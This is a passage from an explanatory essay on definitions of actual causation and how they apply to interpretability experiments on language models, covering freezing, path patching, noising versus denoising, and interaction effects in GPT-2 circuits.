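In a network, the original definition can count a component as a cause because it feeds a head that was inactive. The modified definition avoids this more simply, because it doesn't allow the inactive head to be activated. It also doesn't need part (b), because restoring X while W stays at its actual values reproduces the actual run.

All three definitions count every but-for cause as a cause. Halpern also proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both of the others, but the converse is false. In an election where A gets 17 votes, B gets 2 and C gets none, the earlier definitions count the two votes for B as causes of A's victory, because if eight of A's voters had chosen C, a B voter's switch to C would have produced a tie. Votes for B are not causes under the modified definition. A language model also chooses among many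 candidates, so the earlier definitions could count a head that supports "John" as a cause of the answer "Mary", because it didn't support some third name.

### Freezing, path patching and direct effects

Interpretability researchers already freeze components. Wang and colleagues use "freeze" to mean patching an activation back to its original value on the same prompt after editing something earlier in the network. They do this in path patching, a method that measures one head's effect on another part of the network along chosen paths.

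To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they record activations on the normal prompt and on one with three unrelated names. They then rerun the normal prompt, replacing that head's activation with the one from the other prompt and freezing every other head. The MLPs and normalisation steps respond as usual. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had large positive direct effects. Removing these three heads while leaving the others free to respond lowered the margin by only 5%.

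Freezing thus revealed a dependence that ablation largely hid, as it does for P in the invented network. The comparison is inexact because Wang and colleagues averaged margins over more than 200 pairs of prompts, whereas AC2 concerns one outcome in one context. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) describes a version for single outputs that keeps one normal prompt and averages over many alternative prompts.

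Their general method gives each route through the network its own copy of the input. In the network with a backup, P affects the margin directly and through B. Giving each route its own copy of P turns the margin into

Y = P₁ + 0.8 × max(0, 3 − P₂)

Setting P₁ to 0 and leaving P₂ at 3 gives 0, the same result as ablating P with B frozen. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that their method computes what Pearl called a path-specific effect.

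Pearl developed that notion for mediation analysis, which separates the direct effect of a treatment from its effect through intermediate variables. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguishes two kinds of direct effect. If Z stands for the intermediate variables, and X changes from x to x′, they are

natural direct effect: Y(x′, Z(x)) − Y(x, Z(x))

controlled direct effect: Y(x′, z) − Y(x, z)

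The natural direct effect holds Z at the values it had before X changed, while the controlled direct effect holds Z at any value z the analyst chooses. Pearl imagines a drug that works only with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only if treated with the drug. The patient is currently untreated and so takes no aspirin, which means the drug has no natural direct effect. It does have a controlled direct effect if the analyst fixes the aspirin at a positive dose. The modified definition matches the natural effect in using actual values, while the original definition is closer to the controlled effect because it lets the analyst choose the values.

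In the network with a backup, the natural direct effect of ablating P is 0 − 3 = −3. The natural indirect effect, which leaves P at 3 but sets B to the value it would have had without P, is 5.4 − 3 = +2.4. The two sum to −0.6, the effect measured by ordinary ablation. A small ablation effect can therefore be the sum of two large effects in opposite directions.

Halpern and Pass use a similar separation to argue that freezing is not just an ad hoc way to get Suzy's case right. Suppose gender affects a loan decision through salary and through the lender's view of how reliable the applicant is. A regulator who accepts the influence of salary can isolate it by holding the lender's view at its actual value.

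The Halpern–Pearl definition doesn't specify in advance which components to freeze, whereas path patching and direct effects each follow a protocol that does. AC2 requires only that some set works, so the analyst may have to search for one, and each additional component doubles the number of sets to try.

A fixed rule about which components to freeze can miss causes. Suppose an early component U activates two heads that each write 2, and the threshold is again 1. Ablating U changes the answer. But if we test one route at a time and freeze the other, the frozen head still supplies 2 and the answer stays the same. Halpern uses this structure against Hitchcock's 2001 definition, which freezes everything off a single path. The Halpern–Pearl definition counts U as a cause because it also allows an empty witness, where nothing is frozen. A researcher using path patching could find U too, but only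 by patching both routes together.

### Witnesses that give the wrong verdict

Searching for any witness that works can also find too many causes. In a case that Halpern takes from Hitchcock, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives, as he would have if neither had added anything. If we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies. All three definitions therefore count the antidote as a cause of his survival, which seems wrong. The modified definition can also count a switch as a cause if the causal model has a separate variable for each route.

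A network could contain the same arrangement. Suppose head X writes +3 to the margin and also activates head T, which writes −3, while the rest of the network contributes 2:

Y = 2 + 3X − 3T, with T = X

Here X and T are 1 when active and 0 when silent. The margin is 2 with or without X, but if T is frozen at 1, ablating X lowers the margin to −1. The definition therefore counts X as a cause of the right answer, even though X only cancels damage that it caused.

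This is hard to fix because the equations match those of a backup. If we let S = 1 − T, the margin becomes −1 + 3X + 3S, and S turns on when X turns off, as a backup would. Any rule based only on the equations must treat the two networks alike. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded more generally that there must be more to causation than the structural equations.

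Halpern's remedy ranks situations by how normal they are and excludes witnesses that require a situation less normal than the actual one. A witness in which the assassin poisons the coffee when there is no antidote contradicts the story, so Halpern excludes it. But Suzy's witness also contradicts its story, because in it Billy throws accurately, nothing is in the way, and his rock still doesn't hit. Halpern therefore needs a reason to allow Suzy's witness and exclude the assassin's. For a network, the obvious measure of normality is whether a state occurs on real prompts, and by that measure freezing components looks suspect in general.

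### States that no prompt produces

In the network with a backup, P and B are never both inactive in a natural run, because B becomes active whenever P is weak, yet the witness for P requires both to be inactive. In a real network, both heads may be inactive on some unrelated prompt, but probably never alongside the other activations produced by the prompt being explained. One can therefore object that the experiment describes a situation the network could not have been in.

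The sharpest result of this kind is about steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations at every token position. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt can produce a steered state exactly, because prompts reach only a countable set of points in a continuous activation space. The theorem doesn't cover freezing, and it rules out only exact matches, so a steered state could still be extremely close to a natural one. Ordinary ablation would probably also produce states that no prompt can reach exactly. Exact reachability is therefore too strict a requirement for any method that edits activations.

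It is more useful to ask how the rest of the network responds to the unusual state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily such states arise. If natural activations fill a circle of radius r, combining one coordinate from each of two natural points can produce a point outside the circle, r√2 from the centre. Freezing mixes values from different runs in the same way. They call the divergence harmless if later computation ignores it, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways that are inactive on natural inputs. They stress that whether it does harm depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

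Defenders of freezing can reply that the witness is meant to test whether the margin depended on P given that B was silent, not to predict what the network would do without P. For that prediction, we should ablate P and let B respond, and the network would still answer correctly. The equation Y = P + B is part of the actual mechanism, and freezing B leaves it intact. Dyrkolbotn adds that holding variables at their actual values can be justified as keeping the imagined case as close as possible to the real one.

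Avoiding such states would also leave some causal questions unanswered. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, analyse which states an experiment reaches, whether or not any prompt produces them. Patching P alone reaches only states in which B has responded, and patching B alone reaches only states in which P is 3. Following their construction, compare the network above with one whose margin is

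Y′ = P + B + 0.2 × (P − 3) × (B + 0.8P − 2.4)

The extra term is zero in every state that patching one head can reach, so only an experiment that sets both heads can distinguish the two networks. With P ablated and B frozen at 0, Y is 0 and Y′ is 1.44. P is an actual cause of the right answer in the first network but not in the second.

In trained models, single patches give weak evidence of some interactions rather than none. Kadu and colleagues examined pairs of attention-layer outputs in 185 runs of three language models. In 171 runs, the kind of interaction that single patches tend to miss was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both outputs instead of just one.

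But the reply fails if the frozen state activates a pathway that is otherwise inactive. Suppose the rest of the network contributes 2 to the margin, and a later neuron H = max(0, 2 − P − B) subtracts its value from that margin. In natural runs P + B is at least 2.4, so H is always 0. With P ablated and B frozen, H rises to 2 and the margin falls to 0. Without H, the margin would have been 2 and the answer would not have changed. P therefore passes AC2 only because of a neuron that is never active in natural runs. Freezing H as well would restore the answer, but the definition requires only one successful witness, so P still counts as a cause.

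Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often interventions succeed in this way. In four language models, they planted hidden pathways that were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so they knew which successes depended on those pathways. Measuring how far an edited activation lay from natural ones was a poor way to find these cases. On a task about gendered pronouns, the edits that worked through planted pathways tended to be closer to natural activations than the other edits were. A better test restricted later neurons to the ranges they show in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the margin disappeared. This test was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination of values was unnatural.

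In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on subject-verb agreement for one method that searched for an effective direction after excluding the main ones. Liu and Chen studied patching and trained interventions rather than freezing, but a search through many witnesses that keeps whatever changes the answer may also favour hidden pathways.

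Kadu and colleagues directly measured how one pair of components in GPT-2 small interact. They changed heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, while fixing the output of a later head that copies the right name. In some runs they fixed the copying head at its normal output, as freezing does. They then checked whether replacing the copying head's output had the same effect as before. In the median run, the effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size, although the largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts met both of the size limits they had set in advance, but a comparison with control heads was inconclusive. The two heads' outputs therefore combined almost additively, and there was little sign that freezing one distorted the effect of the other. The experiment did not pair a primary head with its backup.

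## The view that a cause must produce its effect

Freezing can make a head count as a cause of the right answer even when the head only cancels damage it did itself. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several stricter accounts, in which a cause must also help produce the outcome.

### Dependence and production

Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, argues that the word "cause" covers two relations between events. One is but-for dependence. The other, which he calls production, is what we have in mind when we say that one event helped to generate another. The two usually coincide, but Suzy's throw produces the shattering of the bottle even though the shattering doesn't depend on it. The reverse also happens. Heavy rain in April saves a forest from burning in May, and in June lightning sets it on fire. Without the rain there would have been no June fire, yet the rain did nothing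 to produce one. (This is double prevention, because the rain stopped something that would have stopped the June fire.)

Hall separates production from but-for dependence because they obey different principles. Production is transitive, it runs through an unbroken sequence of intermediate events, and whether it occurs depends only on the laws of nature and the process itself. But-for dependence breaks all three principles, but it can hold between omissions, such as a failure to water a plant, while production can't.

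Hall uses the rule about nearby events to argue that Suzy's throw broke the bottle. If Billy had stayed at home, nobody would doubt that it did. Her throw and the rock's flight are almost the same when Billy is there, so they have the same causal structure. The match isn't perfect, since Billy's rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on hers, and Hall leaves open how close the match has to be.

A researcher could apply the same reasoning to a network by deleting a backup head and checking that the primary head still produces the answer by the same route. In the invented network with a backup, the route stays exactly the same, because P writes 3 to the margin whether or not B exists. But deleting the backup in a real transformer would slightly change the inputs to later components.

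Hall also offers a tentative analysis of production in terms of sufficiency. A set of events at one time is sufficient for a later event if the laws guarantee the later event given that those events occur and no others do. The nearest experiment in a network is to ablate everything outside a circuit and check whether the network still gives the same answer. The choice of ablation determines what counts as the other events not occurring. Hall says he is much more confident of the distinction between production and dependence than of this analysis.

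### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a related test for tort law. In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) describe his work as the most influential of recent years on the subject. Under his test, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS), meaning that it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without it.

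Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, translates the test into structural equations. A set of values is sufficient for an outcome E if the equation for E gives that outcome whatever values the other variables take. C is then a direct cause of E if there is a set W of actual values such that

W together with C is sufficient for E, and W alone is not.

C is a cause of E if a chain of direct causes leads from C to E.

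When two rocks hit the bottle at once, each throw is sufficient by itself and the empty set isn't, so each throw is a cause. The same goes for two heads that each add 2 to a margin with a threshold of 1, as long as nothing else can lower the margin. If another component could have added −5 but added 0, neither head is sufficient alone. The component's 0 is then a necessary part of the sufficient set, so it is a cause too.

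In late preemption, a chain leads from Suzy's throw, through her rock's impact, to the shattering, and no such chain starts from Billy's throw. But relying on chains brings back the boulder problem, because the boulder then counts as a cause of the hiker's survival. And if only Billy throws, Suzy's failure to throw counts as a cause of the shattering because it let his rock hit. Beckers calls this last result unacceptable.

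### The switch

The hardest case for all these accounts is a switch S that sends current through one of two circuits, C₁ or C₂, either of which turns on a light Y:

C₁ = S

C₂ = 1 − S

Y = 1 if C₁ = 1 or C₂ = 1, otherwise 0

The switch is actually at 1, and the light would be on either way. In Hall's version of the story, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, and the train arrives at the same time and in the same manner as it would have on the left-hand track. Beckers (2026) notes in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* that most philosophers deny that flipping the switch caused the arrival.

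The modified Halpern–Pearl definition counts S as a cause because the light goes off if we freeze C₂ at its actual value of 0 and set S to 0. Andreas and Günther regard this as a problem of principle, because freezing gives the wrong answer here for the same reason that it gives the right one with Suzy and Billy. Halpern's normality ranking can exclude the switch. But if it also excludes the witness for Suzy's throw, the bottle can be saved only by changing both throws, which makes Billy's throw part of a joint cause.

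In work published in 2017 and 2018, Beckers and Joost Vennekens added a condition to the NESS test that some alternative value of the cause must not be a NESS cause of the same outcome. This excludes the switch, because S = 0 would have caused the light to be on through C₂. But it also excludes Suzy's throw, because her not throwing would have caused the shattering through Billy's rock. They defended this result for early preemption by appealing to probabilities, and used the timing of events to deal with late preemption.

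Beckers next proposed a definition that compares causal paths. C must be a NESS cause of E along some path, and an alternative value of C must not be a NESS cause of E along that path or any part of it. Suzy's throw counts as a cause because, without it, Billy's rock would have caused the shattering. But the switch also counts as a cause, since S = 1 acts through C₁ and S = 0 would have acted through C₂.

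Andreas and Günther's regularity theory does separate the two cases. In the version Beckers sets out, one starts with the equations and the actual facts, then discards just enough facts that the outcome no longer follows. A candidate is a cause if adding it makes the outcome follow again. The equations for everything downstream of the candidate must stay, and any discarded fact that is neither upstream nor downstream of it must be abnormal.

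In the case of the trainee assassin whose supervisor stands ready to shoot, we can keep the fact that the supervisor didn't shoot, and discard the supervisor's readiness along with the trainee's shot and its effects. The remaining facts leave open whether the victim dies, and adding the trainee's shot settles it. In the switch case, the equations alone guarantee that the light is on, whichever facts we discard, so S can't be what settles it.

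The theory's weak point is its condition about abnormality. Beckers imagines that the victim survives and reaches a hospital, where a trainee surgeon saves them while a supervisor stands ready to operate. The equations are the same as for the assassins, but the supervisor's readiness is normal. Under the theory, we therefore can't discard it, and the trainee doesn't count as a cause of the survival. The meaning of "abnormal" is even less clear in a network. Andreas and Günther usually treat events as abnormal and omissions as normal, but an activation of zero isn't necessarily the neutral one, as the noisy results of zero ablation suggest.

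### Productive actual causation

Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, try to separate switches from preemption using only the equations. Suppose X has the actual value x and the outcome is Y = y. To test whether X = x is a cause, choose an alternative value x′ and a witness set W. The witness may include only variables that would keep their actual values if X changed to x′, but the analyst may set them to any values. X = x is a cause if some choice meets three conditions:

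- Dependence: changing X to x′ and setting W to the chosen values changes the outcome, and no smaller group of these variables could change it, whatever values W's members took.
- Production: a path leads from X to Y, and every variable between them changes under this intervention and is itself a cause of the outcome.
- Asymmetry: if X had been x′, then X = x′ would not have met the first two conditions for the same outcome.

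In the switch case, both circuits change when S changes, so neither can be in the witness. Without a witness, the light stays on when S changes, so the light doesn't depend on S and S isn't a cause.

In late preemption, Suzy's throw meets all three conditions. Billy's throw doesn't depend on hers, so it can be in the witness. The bottle survives if neither child throws, but not if only one throw is cancelled. Suzy's hit changes and is itself a cause, and restoring her throw always breaks the bottle. Billy's throw fails the production condition because it could act only through his rock's hit, which stays at 0 in the test.

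When both rocks hit at once, each throw is a cause by itself because the analyst can set the other throw to 0. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition doesn't allow that setting.

| Account | Switch | Suzy's throw, early preemption | Suzy's throw, late preemption | Each of two simultaneous throws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | cause | cause | cause | part of a joint cause |
| NESS | cause | cause | cause | cause |
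| Beckers and Vennekens | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause | cause |
| Path-based NESS | cause | cause | cause | cause |
| Andreas and Günther | not a cause | cause | cause | cause |
| Lee and Bareinboim | not a cause | not a cause without further detail | cause | cause |

The verdicts for Andreas and Günther assume that throwing a rock, or being ready to, is abnormal.

Lee and Bareinboim also give an algorithm for their definition. On random models with 20 variables, its median running time was under a second when each variable had at most three direct inputs. Its speed advantage over other definitions shrank as the number of inputs grew. This matters for transformers because a late component takes input from every earlier one through the residual stream.

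### When preemption has the structure of a switch

A coarse model of preemption explains the table's entry for early preemption. Suppose the model contains only Suzy's throw X and the shattering Y, and treats Billy's readiness as given. The bottle breaks whether or not Suzy throws, because Billy will throw if she doesn't. So Y = 1 if X = 1 or X = 0, which is also the equation for the switch when its two circuits are left out. Lee and Bareinboim conclude that any definition that rules out switches as causes must also rule out Suzy's throw in this coarse model. The model needs more detail to distinguish the two cases.

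One option is to add intermediate variables, such as the hits in late preemption, and another is to describe the outcome in more detail. In their example, Alice and Bob each send a file to a server that keeps only the first to arrive, which is Alice's. Only Alice's upload is a cause if the outcome records whose file the server holds, but both uploads are causes if it records only that the server holds a file. For early preemption, they suggest either recording who broke the bottle or treating Billy's restraint as a free choice that the analyst may hold fixed, as lawyers do when a voluntary act breaks a chain of causes.

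These last two suggestions don't help much with a network, because the token "Mary" doesn't show which head supplied it and heads make no free choices. That leaves the intermediate activations, but the verdict can then depend on which activations the analyst selects.

Suppose a gate G controls which of two heads a later layer reads. If G is 1 the layer reads head Z, and if G is 0 it reads head Q. On this prompt both heads carry "Mary", and G is 1. The answer is "Mary" whatever the gate does. Applying Lee and Bareinboim's definition to four models of this one network gives:

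| Heads that the model treats as variables | Condition for the answer "Mary" | Is the gate a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| neither | always met | no |
| Q only | G = 1 or Q = 1 | yes |
| Z only | G = 0 or Z = 1 | no |
| both | Z = 1 if G = 1, Q = 1 if G = 0 | no |

If the causal model includes Q but not the signal that the layer receives from Q, the gate seems to supply "Mary" itself, with Q as an independent alternative. Silencing Q and flipping the gate together removes the answer, so the gate is a cause. Q is also a cause, even though the layer never read it. If we add a variable for the signal, the gate becomes the only cause, just as Suzy's throw does once the model includes the hits.

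With both heads in the model, the gate fails the asymmetry condition, because G = 0 would have produced "Mary" from Q just as G = 1 produces it from Z. Lee and Bareinboim prove that adding more variables can't reverse this kind of rejection if the gate has two values and still acts directly on the outcome.

The path-based NESS definition is sensitive to different details. If the causal model includes both heads but has no variables for the signals the layer receives, both settings of the gate act along the same direct path, and the gate isn't a cause. Adding a variable for each signal gives the two settings different paths and makes the gate a cause. So a claim about whether a gating head caused an answer is incomplete unless it lists the activations in the causal model. Modelling both routes in equal detail at least avoids the lopsided model in which the gate gets credit for what Z supplied.

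The same issue affects backup heads. In the invented network, B rises when P falls, so Lee and Bareinboim's definition excludes B from the witness. Ablating P alone doesn't break the answer, so under this definition P isn't a cause of the answer, even though P supplied the entire margin. P is a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition.

The definition can still count P as part of a cause if we pair P with a signal A that B needs and that doesn't depend on P. Removing A and ablating P together breaks the answer, and neither change does so alone. But if P needs A too, removing A is enough to break the answer, and the dependence condition excludes the pair. Two heads that copy the same name probably share much of their input, so this pairing may often fail. This is a serious weakness for networks with backups, and the definition's success with Suzy's throw doesn't offset it.

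### Whether intuitions can settle the matter

Lee and Bareinboim present their definition as the first of its kind to classify all the standard cases correctly. This counts strongly in its favour only if the standard verdicts are reliable. Beckers doubts that they are, and cites Andreas and Günther's record as evidence. Over seven papers, Andreas and Günther proposed seven definitions of causation and defended them with much the same examples. In several early papers they held that early preemption and the switch differ in structure, and criticised other definitions for missing the difference. Their later accounts need the abnormality condition to keep the verdicts on variants of the switch consistent. Beckers argues that intuitions can't serve as fixed data when their own proponents have revised them in this way.

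People largely agree about the stories of the assassins and the train but disagree about which equations represent them. This fits Lee and Bareinboim's result, since the coarse equations leave out what distinguishes the stories. It also means that we can't check what a definition implies about a set of equations directly against people's judgments about the stories.

Beckers also proves that Andreas and Günther's regularity theory is equivalent, in every model of the kind they use, to a counterfactual definition, which considers what would follow if the cause had been absent. A researcher therefore can't use any experiment on a network to choose between the two, and the contrast between regularity and counterfactual theories is shallower than it appears.

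If intuitions about cases can't settle what counts as a cause, the purpose of causal claims might. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) starts from what they contribute to learning and communicating a causal model. Its definition simplifies a model by removing connections and treating their influence as unknown. X is a cause of Y if Y might have been different without X in some model simplified this way. In late preemption, removing the connection from Billy's hit to the bottle leaves it open whether the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Lee and Bareinboim show that this definition counts the switch as a cause, but this is an objection only for someone who already trusts the usual verdict that it is not.

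This purpose matters less for a network, because a researcher can already inspect every connection. It becomes useful again when the researcher wants a simpler model of the network, in which a few heads represent thousands of neurons. Saying that the gate was a cause then helps a reader work out that the gate feeds the answer, but a reader who wants to know which component supplied "Mary" needs to be told about head Z.

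## The view that interactions should be reported instead of causes

The accounts so far are all used to decide whether a component was a cause of the answer, or part of one. A researcher could instead report how much each component's effect depends on the state of the others. Epidemiologists call this dependence interaction, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues apply epidemiologists' methods to activation patching. They argue that interactions are information about a network, not a nuisance to remove. They don't claim that identifying causes is unnecessary, but it may seem to add little to a full table of interactions.

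### Noising, denoising and the gap between them

In the earlier notation, with a as the clean prompt and a′ as the corrupted one, noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE) of a component M, and denoising measures its pure indirect effect (PIE):

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

The two differ only in which prompt the rest of the network runs on. The interaction term is the gap between them:

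INT = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

It follows that NIE = PIE + INT.

Heimersheim and Nanda's two cases show what the sign means. Suppose components A and B are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run. The output is 1 if either is on (an OR gate) or only if both are (an AND gate). Patching A gives:

| Gate | Clean run | A noised | A denoised | Corrupted run | NIE | PIE | INT |
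|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The interaction is negative when A and B can replace each other, and positive when each needs the other.

Reporting the interaction can distinguish neurons that have the same ablation score. In the earlier example, the redundant neuron A₁ scored 0.04, the same as an unrelated neuron with no backup. But A₁ has a PIE of 0.95 and an interaction of −0.91, while the unrelated neuron has a PIE of 0.04 and no interaction.

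The names can be confusing because Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for the quantity called the PIE here. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and works only together with it. The indirect effect through the protein is zero by Pearl's definition, since the protein does nothing without the drug, but the NIE as defined above is the drug's entire effect.

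Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that mediated interactions can describe real processes. In one of their simplified examples, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation leads to cancer only while the reflux continues, because it heals if the reflux stops. The effect through the inflammation is therefore all interaction. Radiation that damages the gonads causes infertility even after the exposure ends, so the effect through that damage is all pure indirect effect (PIE). A doctor would want to know which kind of damage a patient has. Mutlu, Ikram and Ikram (2019) suggest that some drug treatments and combinations of antibiotics, among other processes, may produce negative interactions.

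### Why a transformer produces interactions

Interactions arise because the residual stream lets information bypass each component. If h is a head's output and r is everything that bypasses the head, including the outputs of the other heads in its layer, then later components receive r + h. Noising corrupts h and leaves r clean, while denoising restores h and leaves r corrupted. If everything downstream were linear, h would have the same effect in both cases. But later layers contain non-linear steps, so the effect of h can depend on r.

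Let Ψ be the function that turns the stream at that point into the output margin. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in its bypass. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖

Here ∇²Ψ is the matrix of Ψ's second derivatives, which describes how sharply Ψ curves. H̄ is the average of that matrix over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs, and the maximum is over the same parallelogram.

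Suppose the stream is a single number z and the margin is 2z − z²/2, which levels off as z approaches 2. The corrupted stream is 0, and the component and its bypass each add 1 on the clean prompt. The margin is 0 with neither addition, 1.5 with either one and 2 with both. So the PIE is 1.5, the NIE is 0.5 and the interaction is −1, which equals the second derivative (−1) times the product of the two changes (1 × 1). A curve that steepened would give a positive interaction.

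The interaction is therefore small when the two prompts produce similar activations, and zero when the effects of the component and its bypass are additive. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched activations of six heads from their clean to their corrupted values, the interactions grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

The result also explains why a common kind of benchmark rarely reveals the problem. Tracr is a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. Researchers use the compiled models to test circuit-finding methods because they already know the right circuit. Of 129 such programs, 99 had interactions below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable of a program in its own set of directions in the stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects usually add. A method that handles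 redundancy badly could therefore still score well on these models.

### How far the two rankings disagree

If interactions were negligible, noising and denoising would rank a model's heads in the same order. Vaidvanathan and colleagues computed the rank correlation between each head's average NIE and average PIE on several tasks:

| Task and corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
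| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

(In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a later year.)

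The two indirect-object results for GPT-2 small come from the same model and task, and only the corrupted prompt differs. An analyst can therefore remove most of the disagreement by choosing a closer prompt, but agreement between the two rankings doesn't show that either has found everything that matters. With the closer prompt, which swaps the names, noising leaves all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help to detect the repeated name, outside the top 26. With three unrelated names, one of those heads ranks second.

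### Heads that one measure or the other hides

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small is a good test of these scores, because Wang and colleagues had already worked out its heads' roles, partly by ablating groups of them. Some early heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads use this information to turn the name movers' attention away from "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name. Two negative name movers lower the right answer's logit. The table gives averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts, in logits, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

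| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | INT | NIE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.58 (1) | −2.28 | 0.29 (12) |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.09 (2) | −1.56 | −0.47 (142) |
| L10H10 | backup name mover | 0.48 (4) | −0.37 | 0.11 (20) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.24 | 1.21 (1) |
| L5H5 | induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.06 | 1.08 (2) |
| L4H11 | previous token | 0.00 (62) | 0.45 | 0.45 (7) |
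| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | 0.37 | −1.25 (144) |

Restoring L9H9 in a corrupted run raises the margin by more than 2.5 logits, but corrupting it in a clean run lowers the margin by only 0.29. Corrupting L9H6 in a clean run raises the margin by 0.47, so someone who only noised it would conclude that it harms the answer. Four backup heads that behave like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE.

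Ranking heads by PIE, which contains no interaction, misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. All nine of these heads are in the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 is in the top 26 by PIE. This is probably because "Mary" doesn't appear in the corrupted prompt, so restoring the signal about the repeated name can't help a name mover copy "Mary".

These are averages, and they describe single answers poorly. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompts is larger than the absolute value of its mean. But the scores are easy to compute for a single pair of prompts. All heads share one clean run and one corrupted run, and each head needs two more, so scoring all 144 heads takes 290 runs.

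### Interactions within sets of components

Researchers usually go on to ablate several components together, which brings in interactions between them. Write Y(C) for the output when the analyst noises every component in a set C, and Y(∅) for the clean output. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ NIE(M) + Σ xINT(T)

The first sum runs over the single components in C, and the second over every group T of two or more. For a pair, the cross-interaction is

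xINT(A, B) = Y({A}) + Y({B}) − Y({A, B}) − Y(∅)

Its sign is the opposite of INT's. It is −1 for an AND gate and +1 for an OR gate, where ablating both inputs lowers the output by more than the sum of the drops from ablating each alone.

Testing pairs of heads can miss redundancy among three. If any one of three heads is sufficient for the output, ablating one or two of them changes nothing. Every NIE and every pairwise cross-interaction is zero, and the whole effect appears in the three-way term. Each head's own INT is still −1, because denoising restores that head while the other two stay corrupted.

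The greater-than task shows redundancy of this kind in a circuit where nobody had previously tested combinations. In GPT-2 small, ablating the layer 1 MLP lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Among the name movers and their backups, Gong and colleagues found that joint ablation caused a drop of 1.30 logits, while the single effects added up to 0.67. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a biological model. Ablating features three at a time had a smaller effect than the sum of the separate effects in 94.1% of 5,000 cases and a larger one in only 0.14%. In a language model, the AND-like pairs described below produce the same shortfall, so a shortfall alone doesn't prove that the features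 are substitutes.

Ablating all 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the margin by 4.75 logits, but ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the circuit alone also had the larger effect on 860 of the 1,000 individual prompt pairs. The other 118 heads contribute 1.44 logits to the margin when the circuit is intact. Once the circuit is gone, they favour the wrong name, and removing them raises the margin by 1.08. Their cross-interaction with the circuit is therefore −2.52. Whether these heads help or harm the answer depends on whether the circuit is intact, which a list of causes would leave out.

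Cross-interactions also show that a negative INT does not identify a backup. Three of the four backup heads that behave like name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are working. But L10H2's NIE rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the three name movers are ablated together, even though its INT is only −0.07. Vaidvanathan and colleagues could look for this change because they already knew which heads to group.

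Without such knowledge, a search over 26 heads has to cover about 67 million groups of two or more. Single patches don't give enough information to replace this search. Kadu and colleagues consider an idealised case in which components feed each other linearly and the output is a cubic function of their values. With two components, the function has 10 coefficients, and single patches into a clean run determine only 7 combinations of them. With five components, it has 56 coefficients, and single patches determine only 16 combinations. Vaidvanathan and colleagues accept that only an exhaustive search is sure to account for every interaction, and hope that grouping heads by function will narrow the search.

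### What one signed number can mean

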